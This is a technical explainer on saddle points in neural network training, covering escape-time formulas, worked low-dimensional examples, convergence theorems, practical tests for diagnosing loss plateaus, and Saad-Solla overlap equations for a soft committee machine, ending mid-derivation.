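# Saddle points in neural network training: how long they delay learning and whether they change the result

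## What a saddle point does to gradient descent

A saddle point is a setting of a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers) at which the error has zero slope in every direction but can still fall. The name comes from the riding saddle, which curves up towards the horse's head and tail and down towards its flanks. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly computing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifting all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Close to a saddle point the slope is almost zero, so the steps are tiny, and the error can stay nearly constant for a long time before it drops. The practical questions are how long this delay lasts and whether it leaves the trained network any worse.

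### Slopes, curvatures and plateaus

The loss is a number that measures the network's error, and the loss surface is the loss seen as a function L(θ) of all the weights θ together. One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L is the vector of slopes and η is the step size, or learning rate. When η is very small the steps merge into a smooth motion, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

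The time t in this equation is the number of steps multiplied by η, so t = 6.9 corresponds to about 690 steps at η = 0.01.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature at that point along perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum; if all are negative, it is a local maximum; if both signs occur, it is a saddle. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) classifies stationary points this way and adds the case in which some eigenvalues are zero. For example, the function x³ has zero slope and curvature at x = 0, but it still falls towards negative x. A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is called a strict saddle. A saddle with no negative eigenvalue,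 where descent appears only in third or higher derivatives, is called a higher-order saddle.

Saddles are probably the usual obstacle in training large networks. Pascanu and colleagues base this argument on results from statistical physics about random functions of many variables. In such functions, a stationary point with high error is overwhelmingly likely to have at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue, and local minima tend to have error close to that of the global minimum. A network's loss is not a random function, so these results are a reason to expect saddles but not proof that they exist.

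A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss barely falls before it drops again. It is easy to mistake for the end of training, and Pascanu and colleagues warn that the flat surroundings of a saddle give "the illusory impression of the existence of a local minimum". Plateaus belong to the transient phase, before the weights settle near their final values. Asymptotic performance is the error reached if training continues indefinitely, and the rate at which training approaches it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, conclude that under mild conditions saddles have little effect on the asymptotic behaviour of gradient descent and related methods. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, point out that computing budgets are finite, so the final model lacks whatever has not emerged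 when training stops. The two claims are compatible because only the first is about asymptotic behaviour. A practitioner with a deadline still needs to know how long the plateau lasts.

### The escape time near a strict saddle

Near a strict saddle θ* the loss is almost quadratic. Let x_i be the displacement from θ* along the i-th eigenvector and λ_i the corresponding eigenvalue. Then

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ Σ λ_i x_i²

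and gradient flow acts on each direction separately, dx_i/dt = −λ_i x_i, with the solution x_i(t) = x_i(0) e^(−λ_i t). Where the curvature is positive the displacement shrinks, and the weights move towards the saddle. Where it is negative the displacement grows as e^(|λ|t). The escape time is the time the weights need to move a set distance away. Setting the displacement equal to an exit distance r and solving for t gives

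t = (1/|λ|) ln(r / |x(0)|)

or in words, one over the curvature, times the logarithm of exit distance over starting distance.

Halving the curvature |λ| doubles the length of the plateau. The other factors appear only inside the logarithm, which is why a saddle with a very small negative eigenvalue delays learning for so long.

The starting distance |x(0)| is measured only along the descending direction, so weights that are far from the saddle in all other directions can still take a long time to escape. Because this distance enters through a logarithm, each tenfold reduction adds 2.3/|λ| to the escape time.

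The exit distance r is partly a convention. It has to be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold and large enough for the loss to fall visibly soon afterwards. Doubling r adds about 0.7/|λ| to the escape time regardless of the starting distance, so the choice hardly matters when that distance is small. If the Hessian has several negative eigenvalues, each direction has its own escape time, and the shortest one determines when gradient descent leaves the saddle. When the starting distances are very small, the direction of the most negative eigenvalue normally has the shortest escape time.

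For gradient descent with finite steps, the displacement grows by a factor of 1 + η|λ| at each step, so the escape time still depends logarithmically on the initial displacement. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020) show in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points* that the trajectory leaves a ball of radius ε around a strict saddle within a multiple of log(1/ε) steps, if the starting point has a large enough component along the descending directions.

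### Two weights

The smallest network with a saddle multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and has to learn to return the input unchanged. Its loss is ½(uv − 1)², and gradient flow reads

du/dt = v(1 − uv),  dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

The stationary points are the origin, where the loss is ½, and every point of the curve uv = 1, where the loss is zero. The loss expands to ½ − uv + ½u²v², which is approximately ½ − uv near the origin. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalue −1 along the line u = v and +1 along the line u = −v, so the origin is a strict saddle with |λ| = 1.

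Start both weights at the same small value ε. They stay equal, and their product u² obeys d(u²)/dt = 2u²(1 − u²), the logistic equation of population growth. Its solution is

u² = 1 / (1 + (1/ε² − 1) e^(−2t))

The product reaches half the target when (1/ε² − 1)e^(−2t) = 1, so t = ½ ln(1/ε² − 1). This is 2.3 for ε = 0.1 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. The weights start at distance √2·ε from the origin and are at distance 1 at the half-way point. For these distances, the linearised formula gives 1.96 and 6.56. Both times are about 0.35 too short because the true growth slows down as the weights approach the target, and this shortfall barely depends on ε.

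The loss curve for ε = 0.001 has a clear plateau. The loss starts at 0.500 and is still 0.497 at t = 4, then falls to 0.125 at t = 6.9 and about 0.0001 by t = 9.

For large t, the gap 1 − u² is close to (1/ε² − 1)e^(−2t), so it shrinks to zero at the same exponential rate from both starts. The two learning curves are identical except that the ε = 0.001 run is 4.6 time units behind, so the saddle only delays learning. But if both runs stop at t = 5, the product is 0.996 for ε = 0.1 and 0.02 for ε = 0.001, which is the point Rawal and DeWeese make about budgets.

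Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this system from a full linear network, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. With suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into independent pairs of weights. Each pair learns one pattern of input-output correlation, with strength s, and has the loss ½(s − uv)². The negative eigenvalue at the origin is −s and the final decay rate is 2s, so a weak correlation both lengthens the plateau and slows the final approach. The researchers also simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and networks with the S-shaped tanh activation, on 32 input patterns. The exact curve approximated both reasonably well, although they expected the agreement for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

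Their solution also covers unequal weights. Gradient flow keeps the quantity c = u² − v² constant, so the weights move along a hyperbola until they meet the curve uv = 1. The value of c determines where they meet it, and the final decay rate is √(4 + c²). If both weights start below 0.1 in size, the rate lies between 2 and 2.00003, so the initialisation scale (the typical size of the weights at the start) has no practical effect on it. A start at u = 2, v = 0 has no plateau and ends with a rate of about 4.5. All the end points have zero loss, so this example cannot be used to test whether a saddle can steer training to a worse minimum.

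### Three weights

With a third weight z, the loss becomes ½(uvz − 1)². Near the origin this is ½ − uvz plus terms of sixth order. There is no quadratic term, so the Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix and the origin is a higher-order saddle. The linearised formula would divide by zero here.

With all three weights equal to u, gradient flow gives du/dt = u²(1 − u³). While u is small this is du/dt ≈ u², against du/dt ≈ u for two weights. The relative growth rate, which was constant before, is now u itself, so the growth is slowest exactly where the weights are smallest. Integrating from ε to a much larger value gives

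t ≈ 1/ε

and so about 10 for ε = 0.1 and about 1,000 for ε = 0.001. Integrating the full equation up to half the target changes these figures only slightly.

| Starting value ε | Time to half the target, two weights | Time to half the target, three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the time with two weights, but multiplies it by ten with three. The rise after this longer wait is also more abrupt, because growth speeds up as the weights get larger. The value of ε again has no effect on the end of training, since close to u = v = z = 1 the gap to the target shrinks as e^(−3t) for every small equal start.

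These are the simplest forms of the two escape laws, in which escape time depends on the logarithm of the starting size for a strict saddle and on a power of it for a higher-order one. Both laws carry over to full networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) found that, for starting size ε, escape times are of order log(1/ε) with two layers and ε^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 layers.

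### Why almost every start escapes, and how late

From some starting points, gradient descent never escapes the saddle. In the two-weight example, if v = −u at the start, the equality persists and du/dt = −u(1 + u²), so both weights shrink to zero and the loss settles at ½. Off the line v = −u, let a = (u + v)/2 be the displacement along the descending direction and b = (u − v)/2 the displacement across it. Then da/dt = a(1 − a² + b²), so any nonzero a grows until the product uv reaches 1. Because the line has no area, a start drawn from any continuous distribution over the plane misses it with probability one.

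Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that the same holds for strict saddles in general. Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable and its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. If the step size is fixed below 1/ℓ and the starting point is drawn from a continuous distribution, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

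The proof extends the picture of the line. By the stable manifold theorem, all points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle forever lie on a curved surface with as many dimensions as the Hessian has non-negative eigenvalues. At least one eigenvalue is negative, so this surface has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore no volume. Gradient descent could also start further away and land on the surface later. But with a step size below 1/ℓ, one step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the points that reach a set without volume in one step also form a set without volume. The same is true for any number of steps. The starting points that land on the surface after one step, two steps and so on therefore form countably many sets without volume, and their union has no volume either.

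Others have since relaxed the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to stationary points that form continuous families, as the minima on the curve uv = 1 do, and to some losses without a global bound ℓ. In 2017, Lee and colleagues extended it to coordinate descent, mirror descent and other methods. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019) covers step sizes that shrink towards zero no faster than in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

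The theorem does not hold without strictness. On x³, gradient flow from any positive start converges to the saddle at zero, so half of all starting points end up there. The origin in the three-weight example is not strict either, so the theorem does not cover it, but gradient flow still escapes it from almost every start. If the product uvz begins negative, the weight closest to zero normally changes sign, and the product then grows.

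The theorem also puts no limit on how long gradient descent can stay near a saddle. In the two-weight example, the start a = 0.000001, b = 0.1 is as far from the origin as the start u = v = 0.1, but it reaches half the target at t = 13.8 instead of 2.3. The wait grows without limit as a approaches zero, and the theorem excludes only a = 0. Long waits are rare in this example, though. If u and v each start at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of waiting longer than a large time t is about 20e^(−t), or 2 in 100,000 for t = 13.8.

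Escape with probability one is therefore a weak guarantee. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, cautions that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence". *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) shows that any nonzero component along the descending directions is enough for escape, but that escape is fast once this component exceeds a lower bound. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues give the example of x² − y² with step size ¼. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5, so a start inside an extremely thin band around y = 0 needs an enormous number of steps to escape. They regard such a start as unnatural, but they also construct losses with many saddles in a row on which ordinary random starts take exponentially long.

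### Teachers, students and overlaps

For networks with more than a handful of weights, we need a model problem in which we can calculate both the starting distance and the curvature. The usual choice is the teacher-student setup, in which a student network learns from random inputs labelled by a teacher network with fixed weights. The generalisation error is the student's expected error on new inputs from the same distribution. In one-pass SGD (stochastic gradient descent, also called online learning in this setting), the student uses each example for only one update. Since every example is new, the average update at a small learning rate follows the slope of the generalisation error itself, and there is no gap between training error and test error.

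*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) reduces training to a small set of differential equations when the number of inputs, N, is large. The networks have a few hidden units, each with a vector of N weights. The equations track overlaps, which are scalar products of two such vectors, here divided by N. Overlaps between student and teacher units measure how far the student has found the teacher's directions. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) uses them in the same way for other activation functions. Time in the equations is the number of examples divided by N. At N = 10,000, Bocchi and colleagues found that the equations closely matched the average of ten simulated runs.

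The overlaps also give the missing starting distance. On the plateau of this model, the student-teacher overlaps grow exponentially, as x(t) does in the linearised calculation, and a random student begins with overlaps of order 1/√N. The escape time therefore includes a term ½ ln N, in units of one over the growth rate, which is 4.6 for 10,000 inputs and 6.9 for a million. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a logarithmic escape time for a student with two ReLU units (zero for negative input, linear for positive). For Gaussian starting weights of fixed size, its formula suggests that the escape time also rises with a slope of ½ against the logarithm of the input dimension.

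## How to tell whether a flat loss curve is caused by a saddle

The escape-time formulas help only if a saddle really causes the plateau. A flat loss curve can also come from a local minimum, from hidden units that no longer respond to the input, or from a learning rate too high for the loss to settle. Four checks, from cheap to expensive, usually settle the matter:

1. Record the norm (length) of the gradient throughout the plateau.
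2. Estimate the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian at several moments.
3. Compare the hidden units, looking for duplicates and for units with almost no weight.
4. Move the weights slightly and continue training from there.

### The gradient norm

The gradient norm should be measured on a large, fixed set of examples, because the gradient of a small batch is mostly sampling noise and stays large even where the true gradient is zero. If the norm on the large set stays large while the loss is flat, the weights are not near a stationary point, and the steps are probably so long that the weights jump back and forth across a valley.

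A small gradient norm that keeps shrinking is consistent with a local minimum. Near a strict saddle, the norm falls and then rises, because the gradient along the descending direction is |λ| times the displacement and so grows as e^(|λ|t). This rise begins long before the loss drops noticeably. In the two-weight example with ε = 0.001, the norm grows by a factor of 54, from 0.0014 to 0.077, by t = 4, while the loss is still on its plateau. On a logarithmic scale, the rise is a straight line with slope |λ|. Once the norm has reached g, the remaining wait is about (1/|λ|) ln(r|λ|/g). At t = 4 in the example, this formula gives 2.6, and the true value is 2.9.

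At a higher-order saddle the line bends upwards. In the three-weight example with the same start, the norm grows fourfold in the first 500 time units and 25-fold in the next 400.

The gradient norm can be small even when there is no stationary point nearby. The function x³ + 0.0001x has a positive slope everywhere, yet gradient flow takes about 180 time units to get from x = 1 to x = −1 and spends almost all of that time near x = 0. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) found that numerical searches for stationary points often stop in places like this, where the gradient norm is at a minimum but is not zero.

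### The lowest curvature

The Hessian of a large network is too large to store in practice. For 600,000 weights it has 360 billion entries, which take up about 1.4 terabytes in single precision. The Hessian-vector product Hv can be computed without storing the Hessian. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients during training, obtains Hv by differentiating the single number ∇L·v. This takes as much computation as a few gradient evaluations.

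The Lanczos method finds the extreme eigenvalues of H using only such products. It starts with a random unit vector q₁, computes Hq₁ and records α₁ = q₁·Hq₁. It then subtracts α₁q₁ from Hq₁, records the length of the remainder as β₁, and divides the remainder by β₁ to get the next unit vector, q₂. The next step computes Hq₂ and subtracts its components along q₂ and q₁, and later steps follow the same pattern. After k steps, the α values form the diagonal of a k × k matrix, and the β values go next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate those of H, and the highest and lowest normally converge first.

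The two-weight example gives a quick test at the origin, where H has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Starting from q₁ = (1, 0) gives α₁ = 0, β₁ = 1, q₂ = (0, −1) and α₂ = 0. The small matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the same as those of H.

Apart from rounding error, the estimate of the lowest eigenvalue is never below the true value. A clearly negative estimate therefore proves that the loss curves downwards in some direction, but an estimate near zero may only mean that k is too small. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) uses this method and notes that a saddle also requires a small gradient norm. It adds that the eigenvalues depend on how the network is parameterised, so they can be compared only between runs with the same architecture, loss and diagnostic data.

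A negative Hessian eigenvalue suggests a saddle only if the gradient norm is also near zero, because negative eigenvalues are common in healthy runs. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports them during language model pre-training, where after warm-up they are at most a tenth the size of the largest positive eigenvalue. In *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, Mizutani and Dreyfus proved that two hidden units with identical incoming weights almost always produce a negative eigenvalue, even where the gradient is not zero.

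*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) applied the test to a real plateau. A four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights had to learn which of K answers belonged to a text string, based on a short selector in the input. The loss stalled at ln K, the value it takes when the model ignores the selector and guesses evenly among the K answers. At K = 20, the highest eigenvalue on the plateau was about 2.8 and the lowest about −0.005. After training converged, the lowest eigenvalue was positive. The lowest eigenvalue varied a great deal between checkpoints, so it is worth measuring more than once.

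The escape-time formula does not apply directly to these numbers because Sahasrabudhe used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent at a step size of 0.001, a displacement along a direction of curvature −0.005 would take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, whereas the plateau lasted about 3,200 steps.

The share of negative eigenvalues is also somewhat informative, at least on average. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used neural networks to test a prediction from random functions, that stationary points with higher error have more descending directions. They searched for stationary points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. They ran 200 searches with a small network on images of handwritten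 digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, half starting near weights saved during 20 training runs and half at random weights. On small photographs, they started from 100 trained networks.

The share of negative eigenvalues at these points rose with the error. Many eigenvalues were also close to zero, so the loss was nearly flat in many directions around the points. Frye and colleagues' result weakens this evidence, since some of the points may not have been stationary. Even if the evidence holds, it describes a trend across many points. It makes a saddle the better guess for a plateau at high loss, but it is not enough to identify the cause in a single run.

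### Redundant hidden units

Redundancy among hidden units can create saddles. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) shows how the best fit of a small network becomes a line of stationary points in a network with one more hidden unit.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one output has been trained to its best fit. One of its hidden units, with incoming weights w and output weight a, contributes aφ(w·x) to the output, where x is the input and φ is the activation function, such as tanh.

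1. Copy the unit, so that two hidden units have the same incoming weights w.
2. Give one copy the output weight sa and the other (1 − s)a, where s is any number. The two always add up to a, so neither the outputs nor the loss depend on s.
3. Check the gradient. Let e_k be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example k, which for squared error is the output minus the label. At the small network's best fit, Σ e_k φ(w·x_k) = 0 and a Σ e_k φ′(w·x_k) x_k = 0. The gradient for the two copies consists of the same sums, with the second one multiplied by s or 1 − s. It is therefore zero as well.
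4. Pull the copies apart, moving one to w + (1 − s)δ and the other to w − sδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½ s(1 − s) δᵀAδ,  with A = a Σ e_k φ″(w·x_k) x_k x_kᵀ

If the small network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of A determine which points on the line are local minima and which are saddles. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, some separation δ lowers the loss, and every point on the line is a saddle. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the points with s between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If all are negative, the minima lie outside that interval.

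At s = 0 or s = 1, one copy has zero output weight. These two points are higher-order saddles because the second-order change in the loss is zero there and the loss falls only at third order. Stationary points also occur when a unit's output weight and all its incoming weights except the bias are zero, and Fukumizu and Amari proved that these are all saddles.

In one of the small cases used to check the theory, a single logistic unit was fitted to 100 noisy examples of a function that needs two units. The fit had w = 0.475 and a = 0.984. A was a single number because there was only one input, and it was positive, at 1.910. The unit was then split equally into two, and the loss was higher at all of a million random points nearby than at the split point, as expected at a local minimum.

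A plateau caused by the minima on such a line can still end. With full-batch gradient descent, the weights settle on the line and stay there. Updates from single examples make them drift along it, without changing the loss, until they reach the part made of saddles. Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three hidden units close to such a minimum, and the loss stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data before it dropped steeply. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, showed for the same kind of model that the noise in online learning can make this plateau much longer than under deterministic gradient descent.

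In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended the classification to any number of copies, for smooth activation functions and squared error. Splitting a saddle gives only saddles. Splitting a non-degenerate local minimum gives either a mixture of local minima and saddles or only saddles, except in special cases where the loss does not change when the split unit changes slightly.

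Computing the cosine similarity between each pair of incoming weight vectors can reveal duplicate hidden units. With tanh units, values near 1 or −1 indicate duplicates, because flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights, incoming and outgoing, leaves its contribution unchanged. The best-known plateau of this type occurs in teacher-student models, when the student units all stay close to the same compromise between the teacher units. Another test is to train a network with one fewer hidden unit. If its final loss matches the plateau, redundant units are a likely cause.

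For ReLU units, duplicates are much weaker evidence of a saddle. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer, including the points where ReLU has a kink and no ordinary Hessian exists. It proves that splitting a ReLU unit into copies with positive shares preserves a local minimum of the usual kind. In a network with a single output, a saddle is marked by an "escape neuron", a unit with zero output weight that still responds to some examples and whose incoming weights can change direction so that using it would lower the loss. A stationary point without an escape neuron is a local minimum.

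This test is easy to apply in practice. When training starts from very small weights, the length of each ReLU unit's incoming weight vector stays almost equal to the size of its output weight, for the same reason that u² − v² stays constant in the two-weight example. The test is therefore to look for units whose incoming and output weights are both small but that are active on some training examples. If none remain, the plateau is a minimum.

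### Moving the weights

The most direct check is to change the weights slightly and continue training. At a strict saddle, a push that multiplies the displacement along the descending direction by ten shortens the wait by 2.3/|λ|. At the higher-order saddle of the three-weight example, it shortens the wait by about nine-tenths. At a local minimum, the run returns to the same loss.

Random pushes are inefficient in a large network because few directions reduce the loss. Bocchi and colleagues counted these directions for their network with squared activations. With 10,000 inputs, four student units and two teacher units, the Hessian at the plateau saddle has 8 negative eigenvalues, 10 positive ones and 39,982 that are zero. A random push therefore typically has about 1.4% of its length in the descending directions.

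The immediate change in loss after a small random push can also mislead. At a saddle with just two curvatures, 2.8 and −0.005 as in Sahasrabudhe's transformer, only about 2.7% of such pushes lower the loss, so a few dozen trials that all raise it do not show that the point is a minimum. Fukumizu and Amari's million trials are convincing because their network had only four weights.

It is better to move the weights along the eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue, which the Lanczos method also supplies, once forwards and once backwards. Averaging the two losses cancels any remaining slope. At a strict saddle the average lies below the current loss. At the three-weight saddle the loss falls in one direction and rises by about as much in the other, so each loss also needs to be checked separately. Training can then continue from the side with the lower loss. The negative curvature may not lead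 to a much lower loss, because points right beside a minimum on a flat line can also have negative eigenvalues.

Pushing the weights once is a different test from making training noisier throughout. Sahasrabudhe found that raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Smaller batches delayed the escape by a factor of up to 1.8, measured in tokens processed. Most of these runs used one random seed, and waiting times varied by 30 to 70% between seeds in the repeated runs, but the trend was consistent across learning rates. A plausible explanation is that the noise mostly pushes the weights along the steep directions, which does not help them escape. A plateau that persists when gradient noise is increased may therefore still be caused by a saddle.

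### Causes that look alike

| Cause | Gradient norm | Lowest eigenvalue | Hidden units | Response to a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict saddle | Falls, then grows exponentially | Clearly negative | Often duplicates, or small active units | Leaves earlier |
| Higher-order saddle | Grows ever faster from a very low level | Close to zero, then more negative | Often very small weights | Leaves much earlier |
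| Local minimum | Shrinks towards zero | Zero or positive | ReLU: no small active units | Returns to the same loss |
| Saturated or inactive units | Small | Often close to zero | Output constant across examples | Little or no change |
| Noise floor | Large on batches, small on the full set | Usually not negative | Nothing unusual | Returns to the same loss |

A noise floor is the loss level at which the random error in each gradient step cancels the progress. For a single weight with loss ½λx² and gradient noise of variance σ², the average loss settles about ησ²/4 above the minimum when the learning rate η is small. Dividing η by ten therefore divides this excess by ten, and the loss starts to fall at once. At a saddle, plain gradient descent with a tenth of the learning rate needs ten times as many steps to escape. But Sahasrabudhe's transformer escaped sooner at lower learning rates, so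 only an immediate drop is good evidence of a noise floor.

Inactive units are easy to find by running all the training examples through the network. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on all of them has zero gradient and cannot recover by itself. A tanh or logistic unit saturates when its weights become so large that its output stays at one end of its range, so growing weight norms are a sign of saturation. Mizutani and Dreyfus describe runs in which the weights drift towards infinity in this way. The loss then approaches a level that it never reaches at finite weights, and the activation's curvature stops contributing to the Hessian.

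Higher-order saddles are the hardest case for a Hessian test. Mizutani and Dreyfus describe an example in a network with two hidden units that learns XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In 1989 Blum found a line of stationary points and took them for local minima. For ordinary target values, the Hessian there has two positive eigenvalues and no negative ones, so it cannot rule out local minima. Other researchers needed higher derivatives to show that the points were saddles.

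Measuring the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue again at slightly shifted weights can help. In the three-weight example, the Hessian is zero at the origin, but where all three weights equal u, its lowest eigenvalue is about −2u. At u = 0.001 that is only −0.002, which is easy to lose in numerical error, but it becomes more negative as the weights move away from the origin. Weight decay hides such small negative values because a penalty proportional to the squared weights adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue.

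### Runs with more than one plateau

Each plateau in a loss curve has to be diagnosed separately. Wu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units on five examples for 500,000 steps, starting from weights of about 0.000005. The loss curve had three similar-looking plateaus. The network left the first at about step 42,000 and the second at about step 152,000, but never left the third. Two groups of small active units remained during the first plateau, one during the second and none during the third, so by the theorem the third is a local minimum. Consistent with this, none of the random pushes lowered the loss there. Five examples are too few to show how common this sequence is in practice.

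Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, found two plateaus with different causes in networks with tanh-like activations. If the network has m hidden units and initial weights of size m^(−α), with α above ½, the first plateau and the drop after it end at a time close to (α − ½) ln m. The two-weight calculation gives the same time when m pairs of weights add up, because their sum reaches the target when m · m^(−2α) e^(2t) is about 1. By then the units have aligned in one direction. Chen and colleagues proved that the second plateau lasts longer than any fixed multiple of ln m when the network is wide enough. Their experiments and heuristic reasoning suggest that it ends when the units separate.

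A loss curve can also flatten when the network is close to the function it is learning. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) trained two tanh units for two million steps on 100 examples of the function 2 tanh(x), once with exact labels and once with labels that had noise of standard deviation 0.2. The weights first slowed near a region where a smaller network could compute the same function, then slowed again near the true function. With noisy labels, they eventually moved to a solution that fitted the noise. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence saddle, saddle, attractor.

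They counted two unstable directions on the first plateau and usually one near the true function. They call these positive Hessian eigenvalues, which normally mean upward curvature, so they are probably using the opposite sign convention. They also prove that with noisy labels the gradient of the training loss is almost surely not zero at any weights that reproduce the true function exactly, so any saddle in the second stretch must lie near those weights, not at them. The redundant-unit construction gives a candidate, because the best fit of one tanh unit to the noisy data is close to 2 tanh(x), and splitting that unit gives a line of stationary points.

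## Calculating the plateau of a two-layer network from its overlap equations

A soft committee machine is a two-layer network that sums the outputs of its hidden units with equal weight, so training changes only the weights leading into the hidden layer. The loss stays on a plateau until the hidden units divide the task between them. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla calculated the height of that plateau, the rate of escape from it and the error that training reaches afterwards.

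### From thousands of weights to a few overlaps

The student has K hidden units with weight vectors J_1 to J_K. For an input ξ with N independent components of mean zero and variance one, it outputs Σ g(J_i·ξ), where g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The teacher has the same form with M units, whose weight vectors B_n have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Write x_i = J_i·ξ and y_n = B_n·ξ. After each example, one-pass SGD on half the squared error changes the student by

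J_i → J_i + (η/N) δ_i ξ,  with δ_i = g′(x_i) [Σ g(y_n) − Σ g(x_j)]

Saad and Solla turn this rule into differential equations in three steps.

1. The error on an example depends on the input only through the K + M numbers x_i and y_n. When N is large, these are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps Q_ik = J_i·J_k, R_in = J_i·B_n and T_nm = B_n·B_m. (There is no division by N here because the teacher vectors have length one.) The generalisation error is therefore a function of the overlaps alone:

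ε = (1/π) [Σ arcsin(Q_ik / √((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_kk))) + Σ arcsin(T_nm / √((1+T_nn)(1+T_mm))) − 2 Σ arcsin(R_in / √((1+Q_ii)(1+T_nn)))]

2. Multiplying the update rule by B_n shows that one example changes R_in by (η/N) δ_i y_n. Each change is tiny, so over many examples the randomness averages out. With α = examples/N as the time variable,

dR_in/dα = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩
dQ_ik/dα = η⟨δ_i x_k + δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

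where the brackets denote an average over inputs. The η² term is the effect of noise from single examples.

3. For this activation the averages have closed forms, which Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write out in full. The η terms all reduce to averages of the type ⟨g′(u) v g(w)⟩, which equals

(2/π) · [C_vw(1+C_uu) − C_uv C_uw] / [(1+C_uu) √((1+C_uu)(1+C_ww) − C_uw²)]

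where C_uv is the covariance of u and v, and so on.

For K = M = 3 and N = 10,000, this reduces the dynamics of 30,000 weights to 15 equations. When η is small, the η² term is negligible and the equations become gradient flow with t = ηα.

### The symmetric fixed point

Early in training, all the student units become alike. Suppose K = M, and set every student-teacher overlap to the same value R and every student-student overlap, including the squared lengths, to the same value Q. The equations for small η become

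dR/dα = (2η/π)/(1+Q) · [(1+Q−KR²)/√(2(1+Q)−R²) − KR/√(1+2Q)]
dQ/dα = (4ηK/π)/(1+Q) · [R/√(2(1+Q)−R²) − Q/√(1+2Q)]

Both brackets have to vanish at a fixed point. Eliminating the square roots gives Q = KR², and what remains is a quadratic equation for R² with one positive solution:

Q = 1/(2K−1),  R = 1/√(K(2K−1))

This means that C, the overlap between two different student units, equals Q, so the student vectors are identical. Each is R times the sum of all the teacher vectors and makes the same angle with every teacher vector. For K = 3, the cosine of that angle is 0.58.

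The error at the fixed point is

ε = (K/π) [π/6 − K arcsin(1/(2K))]

which is 0.0203 for K = 3. A student with zero weights has an error of K/6, or 0.5, so by the time it reaches the plateau the student has already removed 96% of its error.

### Why the loss stays flat while the units separate

To escape, each student unit has to move towards one teacher unit and away from the others. Let its overlap with its own teacher unit be R + r and its overlap with each of the others R − r/(K−1). To first order in r, Q and C stay the same, and all but one of the terms in the equation for R cancel:

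dr/dα = (2η/π) · R / (2(1+Q)−R²)^(3/2) · r

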